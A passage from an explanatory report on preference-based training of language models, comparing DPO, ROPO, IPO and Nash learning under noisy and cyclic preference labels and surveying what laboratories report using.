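A better way to test an assumption is to violate it deliberately and see whether the objective that drops it gains an advantage. Researchers have done this for noise by flipping some of the preference labels used to train language models. Nishimori and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 3.0 points on the original labels and by 5.2 points after they flipped 20% of them, so the added noise accounts for about 2 points of the lead. The rest may come from errors in the original labels or from the loss being easier to train with. Liang and colleagues found that ROPO's lead over DPO grew from 0.5 to 5.0 points when they flipped 40% of the labels. This is stronger evidence that the treatment of noise matters, though ROPO also added new training pairs.

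The evidence on cycles is less direct. In simulated control tasks with deliberately cyclic preferences, self-play found the equilibrium mixture, while a reward-based method converged on a single choice. GPM learned constructed cycles that a Bradley-Terry model couldn't represent. But the first experiment didn't involve language models, and the second tested only the preference model, not whether using it improved a policy.

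Theory also suggests that dropping the transitivity assumption isn't enough to make training stable on cyclic preferences. Chen and colleagues show that repeated IPO training on a rock-paper-scissors cycle can circle around the equal mixture without converging. This becomes more likely with stronger cycles, more aggressive updates, a reference policy that follows the trained one, and a larger share of fresh samples. The last two often improve benchmark scores, so a recipe tuned on ordinary benchmarks could be unstable on cyclic preferences.

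The best results for groups of raters are mathematical, such as the distortion bounds for Nash learning and RLHF. The planted cycles in the control tasks came from several simulated groups, but that experiment tested whether a policy could find a mixture, not whether it treated each group well. Regret has the most direct support because Knox and colleagues tested it on people's actual choices rather than inferring support from a trained policy's performance. However, it improved the fit only modestly.

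A clean test of Nash learning would train the same language model with each objective on two sets of labels, one with a planted preference cycle and one without. The responses and tuning would be the same for every objective. The researchers would then measure each policy's win rate against its toughest opponent, using the known preferences instead of a judge. If Nash learning had an advantage only on the cyclic labels, the advantage could be attributed to its not assuming that preferences are transitive.

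The cycle would have to be uneven to separate RLHF from the Nash policy, because with three equal camps a Bradley-Terry fit leaves a uniform policy unchanged, and that policy is already the equilibrium. In the earlier example with three unequal types of rater, the worst win rate without a KL penalty is 38% for RLHF and 50% for the Nash policy.

Even then, the usual penalty could hide most of the difference. At τ = 0.1 for Nash learning and the comparable 0.4 for RLHF, the Nash policy wins about 48% of comparisons with its toughest opponent and the RLHF policy about 47%. The gap is 1.5 points before rounding, and each policy would need roughly 9,000 comparisons for that gap to be two standard errors from zero. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a typical benchmark could fail to show the benefit of Nash learning even if every prompt produced a cycle like this one.

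### What laboratories report using

Large laboratories' published recipes mostly rely on scalar scores. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes GRPO, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for human preferences on more general requests. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as systems that grew out of Bradley-Terry pipelines, citing reports from 2022 and 2023.

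These accounts are too old to show what the strongest models of late 2026 use. They also don't show that the alternatives failed, since a laboratory may choose DPO or GRPO because it takes little compute, is familiar and is easy to combine with automatically checked rewards. GRPO is a method for optimising a reward, not a theory of raters, and GPRL shows that it can work with preference embeddings as well as a Bradley-Terry score.
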